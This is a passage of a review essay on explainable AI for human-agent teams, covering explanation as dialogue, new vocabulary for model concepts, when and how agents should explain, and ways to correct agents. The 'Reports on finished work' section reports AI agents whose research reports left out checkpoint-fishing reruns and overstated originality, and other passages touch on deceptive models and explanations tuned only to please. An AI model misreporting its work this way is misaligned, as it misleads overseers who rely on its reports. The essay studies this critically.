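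The argument for this is that a good teacher finds out what a pupil already knows, whereas a fixed explanation relies on a guess about that knowledge. Kim and colleagues also value people's understanding for its own sake, because they fear that people will otherwise fall further behind the systems they use. Their proposal is closer to co-learning than most explanation methods, because each side is supposed to build a mental model of the other.

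The first objection is that the method depends on a cooperative agent. Kim and colleagues accept this and recommend examining a model's internals when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive. They also suggest, though this is still only an idea, that researchers could question a model while altering its internals, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with what the researchers could see.

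A cooperative agent may also be unable to explain itself. "Models do not know why they behave as they do", Kim and colleagues write, and they compare models to native speakers who can't state the rules of their own grammar. They suggest that user and model can discover the reasons together, with the user proposing hypothetical cases and the model responding to them. This could work, but the useful evidence would be the model's behaviour in each case, and its statements about itself would add little. The model would also need to work through each case rather than predict its own response, since the prediction might be wrong.

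Such conversations are hard to evaluate because every user takes a different path through them. Kim and colleagues propose testing afterwards whether the user can predict the model's behaviour on new examples, which is a sensible measure. They also suggest using language models as stand-ins for people during development, because human studies are slow and expensive. Hong and Roth's results are discouraging on this point, because their language-model judge matched people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would have matched about half.

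*Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of explanation as dialogue to whole organizations. A co-explainer is an AI system that gives an explanation, takes feedback, updates, and passes unresolved problems to whoever is responsible for oversight. It also adapts to the listener's role. If the assistant delayed an urgent part, the person at bench 2 might want to know how to get it sooner, while an auditor would want a record of who approved the order.

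Herrera and colleagues' position paper proposes a conceptual framework and reports no new experiments, so it provides no evidence that the loop works. The update step seems the most doubtful part. If people reward explanations that satisfy them, the system may learn to give more satisfying explanations without changing its decisions or its real reasons for them. In the workshop, the person might complain that "aisle 4 is busy" is too vague, and the assistant might learn to add traffic figures but still not mention the supervisor's note.

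### New words for machine concepts

A conversation can also fail because the two sides use the same word differently. The assistant may call a delivery "urgent" partly because its order form is long, which no person would mean by the word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines need new shared words for such concepts. A new word would remind the person that the assistant's "urgent" may differ from theirs. It would also be easier to use in a sentence than a long description, for example when asking for a plan that is less "urgent" in the assistant's sense.

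People can describe new concepts with existing words, which is an obvious objection to coining new ones. Hewitt and colleagues reply that conversation would be very cumbersome if speakers had to describe a house every time they meant one. This shows only that new words are convenient, which is less than they claim in their paper's title. Others expect the differences between human and model concepts to disappear as models improve, but Hewitt and colleagues think that superhuman systems will have more concepts that people lack. They also doubt that a complete map of a model's internal circuits would make new words unnecessary, because biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still don't understand the worm.

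A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. To teach it a new word, researchers add another list and adjust only those numbers until prompts with the word produce the intended kind of response. In a follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught a small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, new words for seven concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence replies. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples.

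The researchers then asked the model what each word meant, although it had never seen a definition, and tested its description by putting it into the prompt in place of the word. An accurate description should have the same effect as the word. The longer descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but results varied. One word made the model use "like" far more often and closed the whole gap, while the model's description of that word closed only 32%.

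In the same test, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word, a description that means nothing to people. Yet when Hewitt and colleagues asked it for "a lack answer", its replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, also gave much shorter replies. A self-description can therefore be accurate, in that it reproduces the behaviour, without teaching the user anything.

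People had chosen all seven concepts, so the experiment mainly shows that a model can learn words for human concepts. Nobody tested whether people could learn a word for a concept from the model and use it to predict the model's behavior. The numbers behind each word are also specific to one version of one model, which is a problem for a long partnership. After an upgrade, someone would have to train the word again, and its meaning might change slightly.

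### Reports on finished work

Agents that work alone for hours usually give their partners a written report, but most of the reasons to trust or doubt the result are in the work itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable's achieved no real improvement.

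The agents' reports made their work look better than it was. Both agents had rerun nearly identical experiments, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Fable's working notes described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out. Both agents also overstated how original their methods were. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, already knew the human method and based its own on it, but did not mention this.

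Owen and Bye couldn't tell whether the agents were cheating, confused or incoherent. They looked at one research task with a handful of models, so their findings don't show how common the problem is. But nobody had planted a hint or asked the agents to deceive anyone. The reports misled mainly by what they left out, not by saying anything directly untrue. Epoch's researchers found the omissions because they had the transcripts and knew the field, an advantage people may lose if agents do all the work. Kim and colleagues recommend ending a conversation with a summary that people can share and check, but that summary could mislead in the same way.

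### What a user can check

A user can't look inside the assistant, but can test its explanation as a claim about its behaviour. The easiest way is to work out what the assistant should do next if the explanation is true. If it put bench 2 last because aisle 4 was busy, it should move bench 2 up the list on a morning when the aisle is quiet. Writing the prediction down before seeing the next plan makes the test more reliable, because almost any plan can seem to fit an explanation afterwards. An explanation such as "this order was the most efficient overall" predicts nothing, so the user can't test it this way and has good reason to ask a more specific question.

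The person can also trace the explanation back to its evidence. Mirsky and colleagues recommend interfaces that keep claims linked to their evidence and let users correct mistaken premises. For the assistant, "aisle 4 is busy" might link to the morning's traffic count. Such a link can show that a stated fact is true without showing that it influenced the decision. In the workshop, the traffic count would be accurate, but the supervisor's note would still be the reason for the decision. After a long task, the person should ask the agent to list every attempt, including failed ones, and compare the list with the system's log, because the agent may leave attempts out.

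To find that out, the person can test the assistant the same way as the robot's policy, by changing one input and running it again. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be more self-consistent, describes a version of this test in which the tester changes the input that the model described as decisive in its reasoning. Here, that would be the traffic count for aisle 4. The person should then change inputs that the explanation didn't mention, starting with other people's opinions and the assistant's earlier plans, since models in Young's test were least likely to acknowledge those.

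One rerun isn't enough, because a language model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose the assistant puts bench 2 last in eight out of ten runs with the original list. If it then puts bench 2 first in a single run without the note, that means little, because bench 2 doesn't always come last with the note either. If bench 2 comes last in only one of ten runs without the note, the note almost certainly matters. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 runs for each version of a prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

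Thinking of the right change is harder than running it, but another agent can help. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model propose and run 5 to 15 changes for each puzzling behaviour, for about one or two dollars. They also gave an observer model three tools for reading the target model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions of what a change would do. A user who can rerun the assistant will therefore probably learn more by doing so than by asking it or inspecting it. The owners would need to save each morning's order list, the version of the assistant that planned from it, and whatever the assistant remembered from earlier conversations, or the rerun would test a different assistant.

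## Giving explanations during joint work

An explanation can be faithful, well chosen and easy to understand and still slow the team down, because the person has to take attention away from the work to read it. Suppose a display in the workshop announces the robot's route before every delivery, and reading it takes two seconds. A newcomer waits in the wrong place one time in five and loses 30 seconds each time. If the message prevents all these mistakes, it saves 0.2 × 30 = 6 seconds per delivery on average. Someone with months of practice goes to the wrong place only one time in twenty, so the same message saves them 1.5 seconds, which is less than it takes to read. A diagram of the robot's decision tree that takes eight seconds to read would slow both of them down:

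| Average time gained per delivery | Newcomer | Experienced partner |
|---|---|---|
| Short message (2 s to read) | +4 s | −0.5 s |
| Decision tree (8 s to read) | −2 s | −6.5 s |

The tree would be more useful if the newcomer studied it before the shift. If five minutes of study cut their mistakes from one in five to one in twenty, it would save 4.5 seconds per delivery and make up for the time spent studying after 67 deliveries. So the designer has to choose when to give each explanation (before the work, during it, afterwards or when the person asks), how much to include, and which channel to use, such as text, speech or a picture.

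### Status messages and decision trees in Minecraft

Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, found a similar pattern in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with them. A person and an agent had to build a house from 89 pieces as quickly as possible. The agent could gather materials and make parts, which it left in a shared chest, but only the person could build. The person could see the agent's view of the game on a second display but could not talk to the agent.

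The researchers wrote the agent's policy by hand, as two decision trees with four end points each. One tree guessed what the person was doing, and the other used that guess to choose the agent's next job. The explanations were therefore completely faithful, which is hard to achieve with a learned network. People worked with one of three displays:

- no explanation;
- a status message, such as "Mine Cobblestone";
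- the full decision tree, with the current path highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. The game stopped every two minutes so they could answer questions about it. The displays did not significantly affect how well people knew what was happening, presumably because they could already see it. Both kinds of explanation helped them understand how the agent made decisions, and the tree helped more than the status message. Only the tree significantly improved their predictions of what the agent would do next.

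The tree no longer looked like the better explanation once people had to work at the same time. In the second experiment, 30 people each built the house alone and then three times with the agent, once with each display, in random order. Paleja and colleagues noticed two clusters in the solo building times and divided the participants into 17 experts and 13 novices. The novices finished significantly faster with status messages than with either the tree or no explanation. The experts were significantly slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display showed both of the agent's trees than when it showed only the tree that chose its jobs.

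Paleja and colleagues report test statistics but no standard effect sizes. I calculate from these that the choice of display accounts for about 30% of the variation in novices' building times that remains after the other factors in the analysis (a partial eta squared of 0.30). For experts, having an explanation rather than none accounts for about 12%. Both figures are probably too high because the groups were so small. The researchers also separated experts from novices only after seeing the solo times. Even the "novices" had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours, so a real beginner might respond differently.

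Paleja and colleagues suggest that the experts could already predict a cooperative agent well enough, so reading about it slowed them more than it helped. The experts' slower times with both trees support this. But the experiment didn't measure where people looked or how well they understood the agent while building, and their workload ratings did not differ between displays. The experts' slowdown was not reflected in opinions of the agent either. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, and overall they considered the agent more intelligent and a better teammate when it showed its tree than when it showed nothing. A designer who relied on those ratings would have chosen the tree, even though it did not help either group build faster.

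### Text and speech in a fast kitchen

Fernandes and Sardinha tested explanations from a learned policy. They used HA², the Overcooked agent with a manager and a worker, and turned the manager's choices of subtask into messages. In a pilot with eight graduate students, a continuous stream of these messages proved overwhelming, because the manager often changed its choice even when the agent's work was going steadily. They therefore limited the messages to four occasions:

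- The person is in the agent's way ("Excuse me, I want to…").
- The agent is about to take an essential step, such as adding the last onion a soup needs.
- The agent has walked a set distance since its last message.
- The agent has switched to a new subtask.

After each message, the system always stayed silent for six seconds, so an 80-second game could contain at most 14 messages. This rule keeps the agent from sending too many messages, but a routine announcement can hold back an urgent one. In a workshop, the designer should exempt urgent messages, such as a warning that the robot is about to reverse.

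Thirty-eight people each played four games in the same kitchen, where a counter in the middle made the players get in each other's way. The agent was silent for 14 people, showed messages in a bar at the bottom of the screen for another 14, and spoke the same messages in a synthetic voice for the remaining 10.

| | No explanation | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
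| Improvement per game | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

People with explanations scored 114 on average, about half a standard deviation below people without them, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.14). The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.86 standard deviations, so it can't rule out that the explanations moderately lowered scores.

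People with explanations seemed to improve faster, although this difference wasn't significant either (p = 0.09). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent, even if they don't help immediately. That would matter a great deal for co-learning, but the results can also be read less favourably. If the average scores cover all four games, the straight lines used to measure improvement start at about 118 points without explanations, 101 with text and 99 with speech, and end at about 132, 125 and 133. On these figures, people who heard the agent started well behind and only caught up by the fourth game. The messages may have taught them something, or may have disrupted the early games until people learned to play despite them. Finding out which would take more games, ideally with some at the end in which the agent says nothing.

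Spoken explanations weakened the bond people felt with the agent, the clearest result among the 13 scales on which they rated it. Bond ratings were 1.42 points lower with speech than with silence and 1.03 points lower than with text. Text did not differ significantly from silence. The overall difference (p = 0.003) remained significant after correction for testing multiple scales, and the type of explanation accounted for about 28% of the variation in bond ratings. One person who worked with the silent agent wrote, "I think we became friends". Another, whose agent spoke, had expected to become more synchronised with it but felt increasingly blocked.

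Fernandes and Sardinha think the cause was that the agent didn't stick to what it said it would do. When a teammate says aloud "Now I'll serve the soup", people treat it as a commitment and plan around it, but HA²'s manager chooses again a fraction of a second later. The text group's agent switched plans in the same way, but several people in that group didn't notice the messages until the later games. One had been watching the middle of the screen and saw the text only in the last game.

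This explanation fits the Minecraft results. Paleja and colleagues' agent finished each job before it chose another, so its status message stayed true throughout the job. People felt closer to the agent when it displayed these messages. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that an unpleasant voice could also have lowered the ratings. The voice came from each participant's own browser, so its quality varied. Only ten people heard it, and the sample was mostly experienced players, who rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. If they resembled the Minecraft experts, they had little to gain from status messages.

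The agent may also have been a worse partner than the original HA². Fernandes and Sardinha trained their own manager for this kitchen by having it play with copies of itself, a method that has often produced agents that people find hard to work with. A better-trained manager might have changed its decisions less often and drawn fewer complaints.

### How often to speak, and when to stop

In 2023, Rui Zhang and colleagues compared teammates that volunteered information with teammates that did not, using a Wizard-of-Oz experiment, in which a hidden person plays the part of the AI. According to Fernandes and Sardinha's summary, people preferred the teammate that volunteered information, but too many messages distracted them, particularly once the two had settled into a way of working together. Teams whose teammate did not volunteer information improved more over time. This may be partly because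 they started more slowly, but it also suggests that messages become less useful as partners get used to each other.

Having a hidden person play the AI is convenient, but it is also a weakness of Zhang's study. A person can judge when a message is worth sending and can then do what they just announced. The results therefore show what people want from a partner's messages, but a learned policy might not be able to provide it.

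*Effect of Adaptive Communication Support on LLM-powered Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Shrutika and colleagues, 2024) varied how often a real agent spoke. Sixteen people played Overcooked with an agent that used the language model GPT-4o. The agent either said nothing, replied only when asked, suggested a strategy about every 20 seconds, or gave instructions for every subtask. Its messages were mostly suggestions and instructions, with few reasons, so the experiment is more a test of how much an agent should talk than of how much it should explain.

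The best amount of communication depended on the kitchen's difficulty. In the easy kitchen, teams did best with the agent that replied only when asked, averaging 83.6 points. In the medium one, teams did better with constant instructions than with replies on request. In the hard one, the two agents that spoke without being asked did better than the other two, but suggestions every 20 seconds worked better than constant instructions. Liu and colleagues think the hard kitchen was too difficult for the model, so people had to spend time working out which of its many instructions were wrong.

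One proposal is to decide how often the agent speaks by comparing the task's difficulty with what the person and the agent can each do. The agent should speak often if only it can cope with the task, but less if neither can, because frequent bad advice makes a hard task harder. This seems sensible, but the evidence is thin. Each person played one 60-second game with each agent in each kitchen, and a single correct soup was worth 53 points, so one lucky delivery could change a score by more than most of the differences between agents. The game also paused whenever people discussed strategy with the agent, which removed much of the disruption that a conversation would cause in a workshop.

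As in Minecraft, people's preferences were a poor guide to performance. More than half preferred the silent agent in the easy kitchen, where it scored lowest. In another comparison, constant instructions led to almost twice as many points as replies on request, yet 56% preferred replies on request and nobody preferred constant instructions. Designers can't ignore these preferences, because someone who finds an agent tiresome may stop using it, so neither scores nor ratings alone are enough to decide how much an agent should say.

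If a system explains its behaviour only on request, people can choose a time when they have attention to spare, but they may never ask for explanations they need. A person who firmly believes that the workshop's robot avoids aisle 3 every afternoon will never ask about the scanner. Even if the robot's behaviour surprises them, they may be carrying a gearbox and forget the question before they put it down. The system could keep a list of the day's surprising choices and offer to explain them during a break.

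### Text, speech or a picture

Spoken explanations are harder to ignore and harder to go back to than written ones, though speech seems the natural choice when people's eyes are busy. *Effects of Feature-Based Explanation and Its Output Modality on User Satisfaction* notes that people can read at their own pace but have to listen at the pace of the voice, and recounts earlier advice to keep spoken instructions short. *Learning from Instructional Explanations* points out that the transience of speech generally increases the load on working memory, because listeners have to remember the beginning while they hear the rest.

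A driving experiment shows how much the choice between spoken and visual information can matter. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024), in *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*, had 41 people drive a simulated racetrack before and after watching an AI coach drive it. One group only watched. A second also heard directions, such as "move the car to the left edge of the track". A third heard the directions and the reasons for them, and a fourth saw the ideal path as a green line on the track and heard the reasons.

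Compared with the group that only watched, the people who saw the green line and those who heard directions alone each moved about 0.3 metres closer to the ideal path. The people who heard both directions and reasons did not improve significantly more than the group that only watched. In interviews, they said the amount of information was overwhelming, even though the directions and reasons never overlapped. Nobody who saw the green line complained of this, although they heard the same reasons. The line showed drivers exactly where to aim, whereas they had to work this out for themselves from a spoken direction such as "the left edge".

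The reasons seem to have been worth including. People who heard only directions gained less top speed than those who watched in silence, perhaps because they concentrated on their position and neglected everything else. But each group had only ten or eleven people, and nobody had to drive while listening. A person who is also steering, or carrying a gearbox, would have less attention left for reasons.

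Where an explanation appears also matters. Wang and colleagues showed an agent's next moves with arrows on the kitchen floor, where players were already looking. Fernandes and Sardinha put their text at the bottom of the screen, and several people missed it. The workshop's robot could project its next turn onto the floor in front of it, so the person would not have to look at a display on the wall. A reason such as "the scanner is running" is hard to draw, so it would still need words or an agreed symbol.

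### Choosing the moment, amount and channel

No experiment has tested a complete method for making these choices. The following order is a proposal that draws on the results above and uses the robot's detour as an example.

1. **Move lasting rules out of the work.** "A running scanner blocks aisle 3" will be as true tomorrow as today, so the person can learn it before the shift, with time to ask about it. During the work, they then need only the changing fact, whether the scanner is running.
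2. **Estimate what each remaining message is worth.** Multiply the chance that the person would otherwise make a mistake by the cost of the mistake, and compare the result with the time the message takes. The prediction test from earlier can supply the chance. A message about an aisle the person already expects the robot to take is rarely worth sending.
3. **Check that the message can arrive in time and stay true.** If the person needs two seconds to read it and eight to walk to aisle 4, the robot has to announce its route at least ten seconds ahead. If it may change its mind within those ten seconds, the designer should make it commit to the route or have it announce only that it is undecided.
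4. **Match the channel to the content.** Show places and directions as pictures near where the person is looking. Put short reasons in text that stays visible until the person has had a chance to read it. Keep speech for messages that the person must not miss, and have the agent speak only about what it will really do.
5. **Reduce the messages as the person's predictions improve.** A fixed timetable would suit some people badly, since one may learn the detours in a day and another in a month. The person should still be able to ask for a reason after the routine messages stop, and the messages should return if their predictions get worse.

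The second step can mislead when mistakes are rare but dangerous. If the robot reverses towards the person once in a thousand deliveries, a warning will hardly ever be useful, but when it is, the time it takes to hear is trivial compared with an injury. The calculation still works if the designer weighs the injury by roughly how serious it is, not by the few minutes of work it would interrupt.

### Recognising overload

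Workload questionnaires may not reveal when explanations give people too much to process. Explanations slowed Paleja and colleagues' experts without changing their workload ratings. Fernandes and Sardinha found no significant difference in workload. Neither did Kaufman and colleagues, although people who heard both directions and reasons complained in interviews of too much information. *Cognition in the cockpit* compared channels for instructing people in a flight simulator and found no significant difference in either their ratings or a separate measure of the load they experienced. All these groups were small, so the studies may have missed real differences. A designer who tests a new display on a dozen colleagues may miss them for the same reason.

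Other people's impressions aren't reliable either. In *The New Social Image* (2026), participants considered a team lead's situation as either the lead or another team member. When the AI often took the initiative, those in the lead's place called it "bossy" and "constantly interrupting", while those in the team member's place thought the lead was handling it well. A supervisor who watches someone work patiently alongside a robot that talks constantly could make the same mistake.

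The work itself gives better signs. One is that the person pauses after messages but then does what they would have done anyway. They may also stop reacting to messages, including important ones, which the designer can check by occasionally asking what the last one was about. The earlier comparison of predictions during a pause and at full speed can also reveal overload. Another worrying sign is that the person follows the agent's suggestions more readily as time gets short. Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of 104 studies, warn that people under time pressure may rely on an AI's suggestions even while they consider it less useful.

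The most direct test is to switch off the routine messages, but not the safety warnings, on a random half of deliveries and compare the two halves. Suppose the newcomer takes 70 seconds per delivery with messages and 74 without, while the experienced partner takes 62 and 61. The newcomer should keep the messages, and the experienced partner would probably do better with them off and a button for asking why. A one-second difference could easily be chance, so the test needs a few hundred deliveries. The designer should repeat it after a few months, when the newcomer may no longer need the messages.

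## Correcting the agent and keeping track of its changes

So far the agent has explained itself to the person, but a person who can see the agent's reason can also correct the agent. Suppose the earlier wrong guess about the workshop's robot were true, and its network had learned to avoid aisle 3 every afternoon because the scanner usually runs then. On one afternoon in five the scanner is off, and the detour wastes 20 seconds.

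The person could mark one of those trips as a mistake, but the robot might then learn to take aisle 3 on Tuesdays, or with light loads. If the robot displays its reason, "afternoon", the person can reject the clock and point to the scanner, and that one correction applies to every later trip. The full exchange has four steps:

1. The agent shows the reason for a decision.
2. The person marks what is wrong with the reason, even if the decision itself was right.
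3. The agent updates its policy.
4. The agent reports what it will now do differently, and the person accepts or undoes the change.

Designers can easily forget the last step, and then the person can't tell whether the correction worked or what else it changed. The robot could report this by replaying its last 100 afternoon trips with the new policy. About 20 of them should switch to aisle 3. If 35 do, the update has made changes the person didn't ask for.

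### Correcting a mail sorter word by word

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that sorts messages into two folders and includes all four steps. The approach is called explanatory debugging because the user in effect fixes a faulty program without writing code. The explanations have to be accurate and complete without overwhelming the user. The user must be able to act on them and reverse any change, and the program must never ignore a correction.

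These demands limited the choice of model. EluciDebug uses a naive Bayes classifier, which does little more than count words, so its explanations can be faithful. It estimates the probability of a word *w* in folder *c* as

Pr(w | c) = (F + p) / (the same sum over all words),

where F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages and p is a number of imaginary extra occurrences, normally 1. The user sees a pair of bars for each word and can drag them up or down, which changes p. If "goalie" has occurred once in each folder, it counts as 2 against 2 and favours neither. A user who drags the hockey bar up until p is 7 makes it 8 against 2, and the word now counts roughly four to one for hockey. The program rescales p as new messages arrive, so that they don't gradually drown out the correction. After each change, small arrows show which predictions have become more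 or less certain, and a grey background marks messages that have switched folders.

In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a classifier trained on only ten messages about hockey and baseball. Forty used the full program. The other 37 saw no explanations and could only put messages in the right folder.

| Average result | Sorting messages only | Correcting reasons as well |
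|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Classifier score (F1, from 0 to 1), short word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Classifier score, all words in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Understanding of the classifier (out of 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

With the short word lists, each action by people who could correct the classifier's reasons improved it about twice as much as each action by the other group. The comparison isn't quite equal, because the people correcting reasons had expanded their list to about 36 words while the other group's program kept ten. However, Kulesza and colleagues had already found that automatically chosen lists of up to 50 words did no better than lists of ten, so the extra words probably helped because people had chosen them well.

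Plain sorting did better in the third row. Once the classifier could use every word, the larger number of labelled messages mattered more than the corrections. Which method is better therefore depends on how much effort a label takes. Someone can file a message in a few seconds, but each label for the workshop's robot requires a trip, which makes correcting reasons more attractive.

The 52% gain in understanding that the paper reports is harder to interpret, because only people who had used the full program received a list of important words, like the one in the program, during the test. Most of their lead came from questions about words with no obvious link to a topic, which such a list would help anyone answer. The result shows that people could read and use the explanation, but not how much they would have remembered without it. Few people in either group understood that folder size also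 affected the predictions, although the full program explained this on screen.

### Teaching a model to ignore something

A neural network has no word bars to drag, so a correction has to reach it through training. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed a method called CAIPI that turns a rejected reason into new training examples:

1. The program picks a case that the model is unsure about.
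2. The model predicts an answer, and a separate method explains the prediction. CAIPI uses LIME, which varies parts of the case, watches how the prediction changes and fits a simple model to the results.
3. The person checks both. If the answer is wrong, they supply the right one. If the answer is right but the explanation relies on something irrelevant, they mark the irrelevant part.
4. For each marked part, the program makes several copies of the case in which that part has a different value and everything else, including the answer, stays the same.
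5. The model trains again with the copies added, and the process repeats.

In the workshop, the robot takes aisle 4 at two in the afternoon with the scanner on and gives the time as its reason. The decision is right, but the person marks the time as irrelevant. The program then adds copies of the trip at eight, eleven and four o'clock, each with the scanner on and aisle 4 as the right choice. A robot that relies on the time will get the morning copies wrong, so training pushes it to base its choice on the scanner instead.

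Teso and Kersting tested these copies on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The shade of the patch indicated the correct answer in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network learned to rely on the patch and got only 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one altered copy of each training picture raised its accuracy to 82%, and adding more raised it above 85%. However, a program played the part of the person and marked the patch without error in every one of the tens of thousands of training pictures, which nobody could do by hand.

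They also asked 17 students to judge a learning program from a record of its training. The students saw the same predictions three times, once without explanations and twice with different ones. Without explanations, 35% thought the program had learned the right rule, compared with 65% when the explanations came to match the right rule and 12% when they did not. Explanations evidently helped these students notice that the program needed correcting, although they could not correct it.

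Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, had already found a way to do without copies. They changed the loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible. For a single case it is

loss = −log p(right answer) + λ₁ Σ (A_d × g_d)² + λ₂ Σ θ².

The first term is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, and the last discourages large values of the network's adjustable numbers θ. In the middle term, which is new, A_d is 1 if the person has ruled out input *d* and 0 otherwise. g_d is the slope of the summed log-probabilities of all possible answers, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to a small change in that input. If the person has ruled out nothing, the middle term is zero.

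Suppose a simple model making a two-way choice gives aisle 4 a probability of 0.9, and its weight on the clock is 2. The slope is the weight times (1 − 2 × 0.9), so g = −1.6 and the penalty is 2.56 λ₁. If training cuts the clock's weight to 0.5 and increases the scanner's influence to keep the probability at 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.16 λ₁. The model can still use the clock, but only if that reduces prediction error enough to outweigh the penalty. Ross and colleagues preferred this penalty to deleting the input because people's corrections can be imprecise.

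In their version of the corner-patch test, which used handwritten digits, the penalty raised accuracy from 55% to about 96%, as high as the network had reached on ordinary digits. They also estimated how many corrections were needed, using a small artificial task with two equally valid rules. Marking about 1,000 pictures made the network switch from one rule to the other, but 50, which a person could mark in a few minutes, were enough if every batch of training examples included some of the marked ones.

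If nobody knows the right reason in advance, the same penalty can produce several models to choose from. The program trains one model, finds the inputs it relies on most, and trains another with a penalty for relying on them. In the workshop, this might produce one policy that relies on the clock and another that relies on the scanner, and the person would only have to recognise the better reason.

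Both methods depend on the explanation being faithful to the model. Ross and colleagues take their slopes directly from the network, but CAIPI gets its explanations from a separate method, LIME. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) relays a warning from Teso that such explanations can be fragile and unfaithful, so a person could waste time correcting a reason that the model never used. Other explanation methods can replace LIME, as *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (2023) points out, so a designer can at least choose a more reliable one.

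### Letting people rewrite the policy

These methods were tested on classifiers. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) let people correct a partner they were playing with. Fifty people played Overcooked for four rounds in each of two kitchens. In one kitchen, a barrier forced the players to pass ingredients to each other. In the other, they could work separately, but mixed-ingredient soups earned more, and passing ingredients over a counter made those soups easier to cook.

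The agent's policy was a decision tree, trained by a relative of the blurred-tree method. It chose large steps such as fetching an onion, which kept the tree very small, with two end points in the first kitchen and three in the second. Ten people worked under each of five conditions:

- They could edit the tree between rounds, with no time limit and up to 16 end points.
- The agent retrained itself for five minutes on their recent play, then showed them its new tree.
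- They saw the tree, which never changed.
- They played with the same unchanging tree but didn't see it.
- They played with an unchanging neural network.

In the second kitchen, people who could edit the tree improved significantly over the four rounds and scored higher than people whose tree stayed the same. Teams whose agent retrained itself also improved. Seeing an unchanging tree had no measurable benefit over not seeing it.

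That last comparison directly tests whether explanation helps co-learning, since the two groups differed only in what they could see. This evidence suggests that explanations are more useful when people can act on them. But a moderate benefit could easily go undetected with ten people per group, and players may work out a policy with two or three end points just by watching.

The neural network was still the strongest partner. In the first kitchen, teams with the network did significantly better than all four groups with trees, although several people who edited their tree beat the network group's best score in the last two rounds. In the second kitchen, the network's lead over the editors was not significant. The editors had started with a much worse agent. When paired with its training partner in that kitchen, the tree had averaged 171 points, compared with 295 for the network. A hand-written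 strategy of passing ingredients scored 408, and none of the five groups came close to that score.

Editing also suited some people better than others. Their ratings of the editing interface averaged 58 out of 100, but some were above 75 and others below 35. In the second kitchen, people who already knew about decision trees improved more. In the first, the editors' scores fell after the opening round and recovered only in the last. Paleja and colleagues compare this to the early conflicts of a new human team. A simpler possibility is that people's first edits made the agent worse. They could look at the edited tree before the next round, but had to play the round to find out how well it worked. A quick simulation of the new tree and a button to restore the old one might have helped them catch and undo any bad edits.

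The agent that retrained itself improved the team's results in the second kitchen, but people there rated it less fluent to work with and viewed it less positively than an agent they could edit. One reason may be that it kept changing in ways they hadn't chosen.

### When the person's categories change too

All these methods treat the person as someone who already knows the right answer. That assumption weakens in long partnerships, because people revise their own ideas as they work. In *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning*, Te'eni, Yahav and colleagues (2023) propose keeping an expert and a learning system in continual exchange, partly to prevent the system's performance from deteriorating. They built a message-sorting program called Fusion and tried it in two case studies on texts from the cyber domain. The experts improved the classifier over time, and both they and the system refined their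 concepts of what they were sorting.

This is closer to co-learning than EluciDebug, whose users understood hockey and baseball the same way at the end of the half hour as at the start. It also makes old corrections less reliable. An expert who decides in March that a phrase signals a threat may decide in June that it is a joke, but the classifier will still follow the March correction. The program should therefore store each correction with its date and reason, so that the expert can find and withdraw it. Case studies show that the arrangement can work, but they can't show that it works better than ordinary training, because they can't separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of labelling more messages.

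Continual learning also affects how people and machines should divide tasks. *Reciprocal Human-AI Collaboration* argues that performance can no longer be the only criterion, because people and machines learn differently. If a classifier is slightly better than the expert at routine messages, dividing tasks by performance alone would give it all of them. The expert would then stop seeing routine messages and would be slow to notice when their meaning had shifted. Sending the expert one routine message in twenty would reduce accuracy only slightly and would let the expert keep correcting the classifier.

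### Corrections the agent cannot take in

Suppose the robot has a clock but can't detect the scanner. On Monday at two o'clock, the person tells it to avoid aisle 3. On Tuesday at two, with the scanner off, they tell it to go straight through. Everything the robot can observe is the same on both days, so no policy can satisfy both corrections. If the scanner runs on 80% of afternoons, the robot's best policy is to detour every afternoon, which is wrong on the other 20%. More corrections won't help, and the person may conclude that the robot can't learn.

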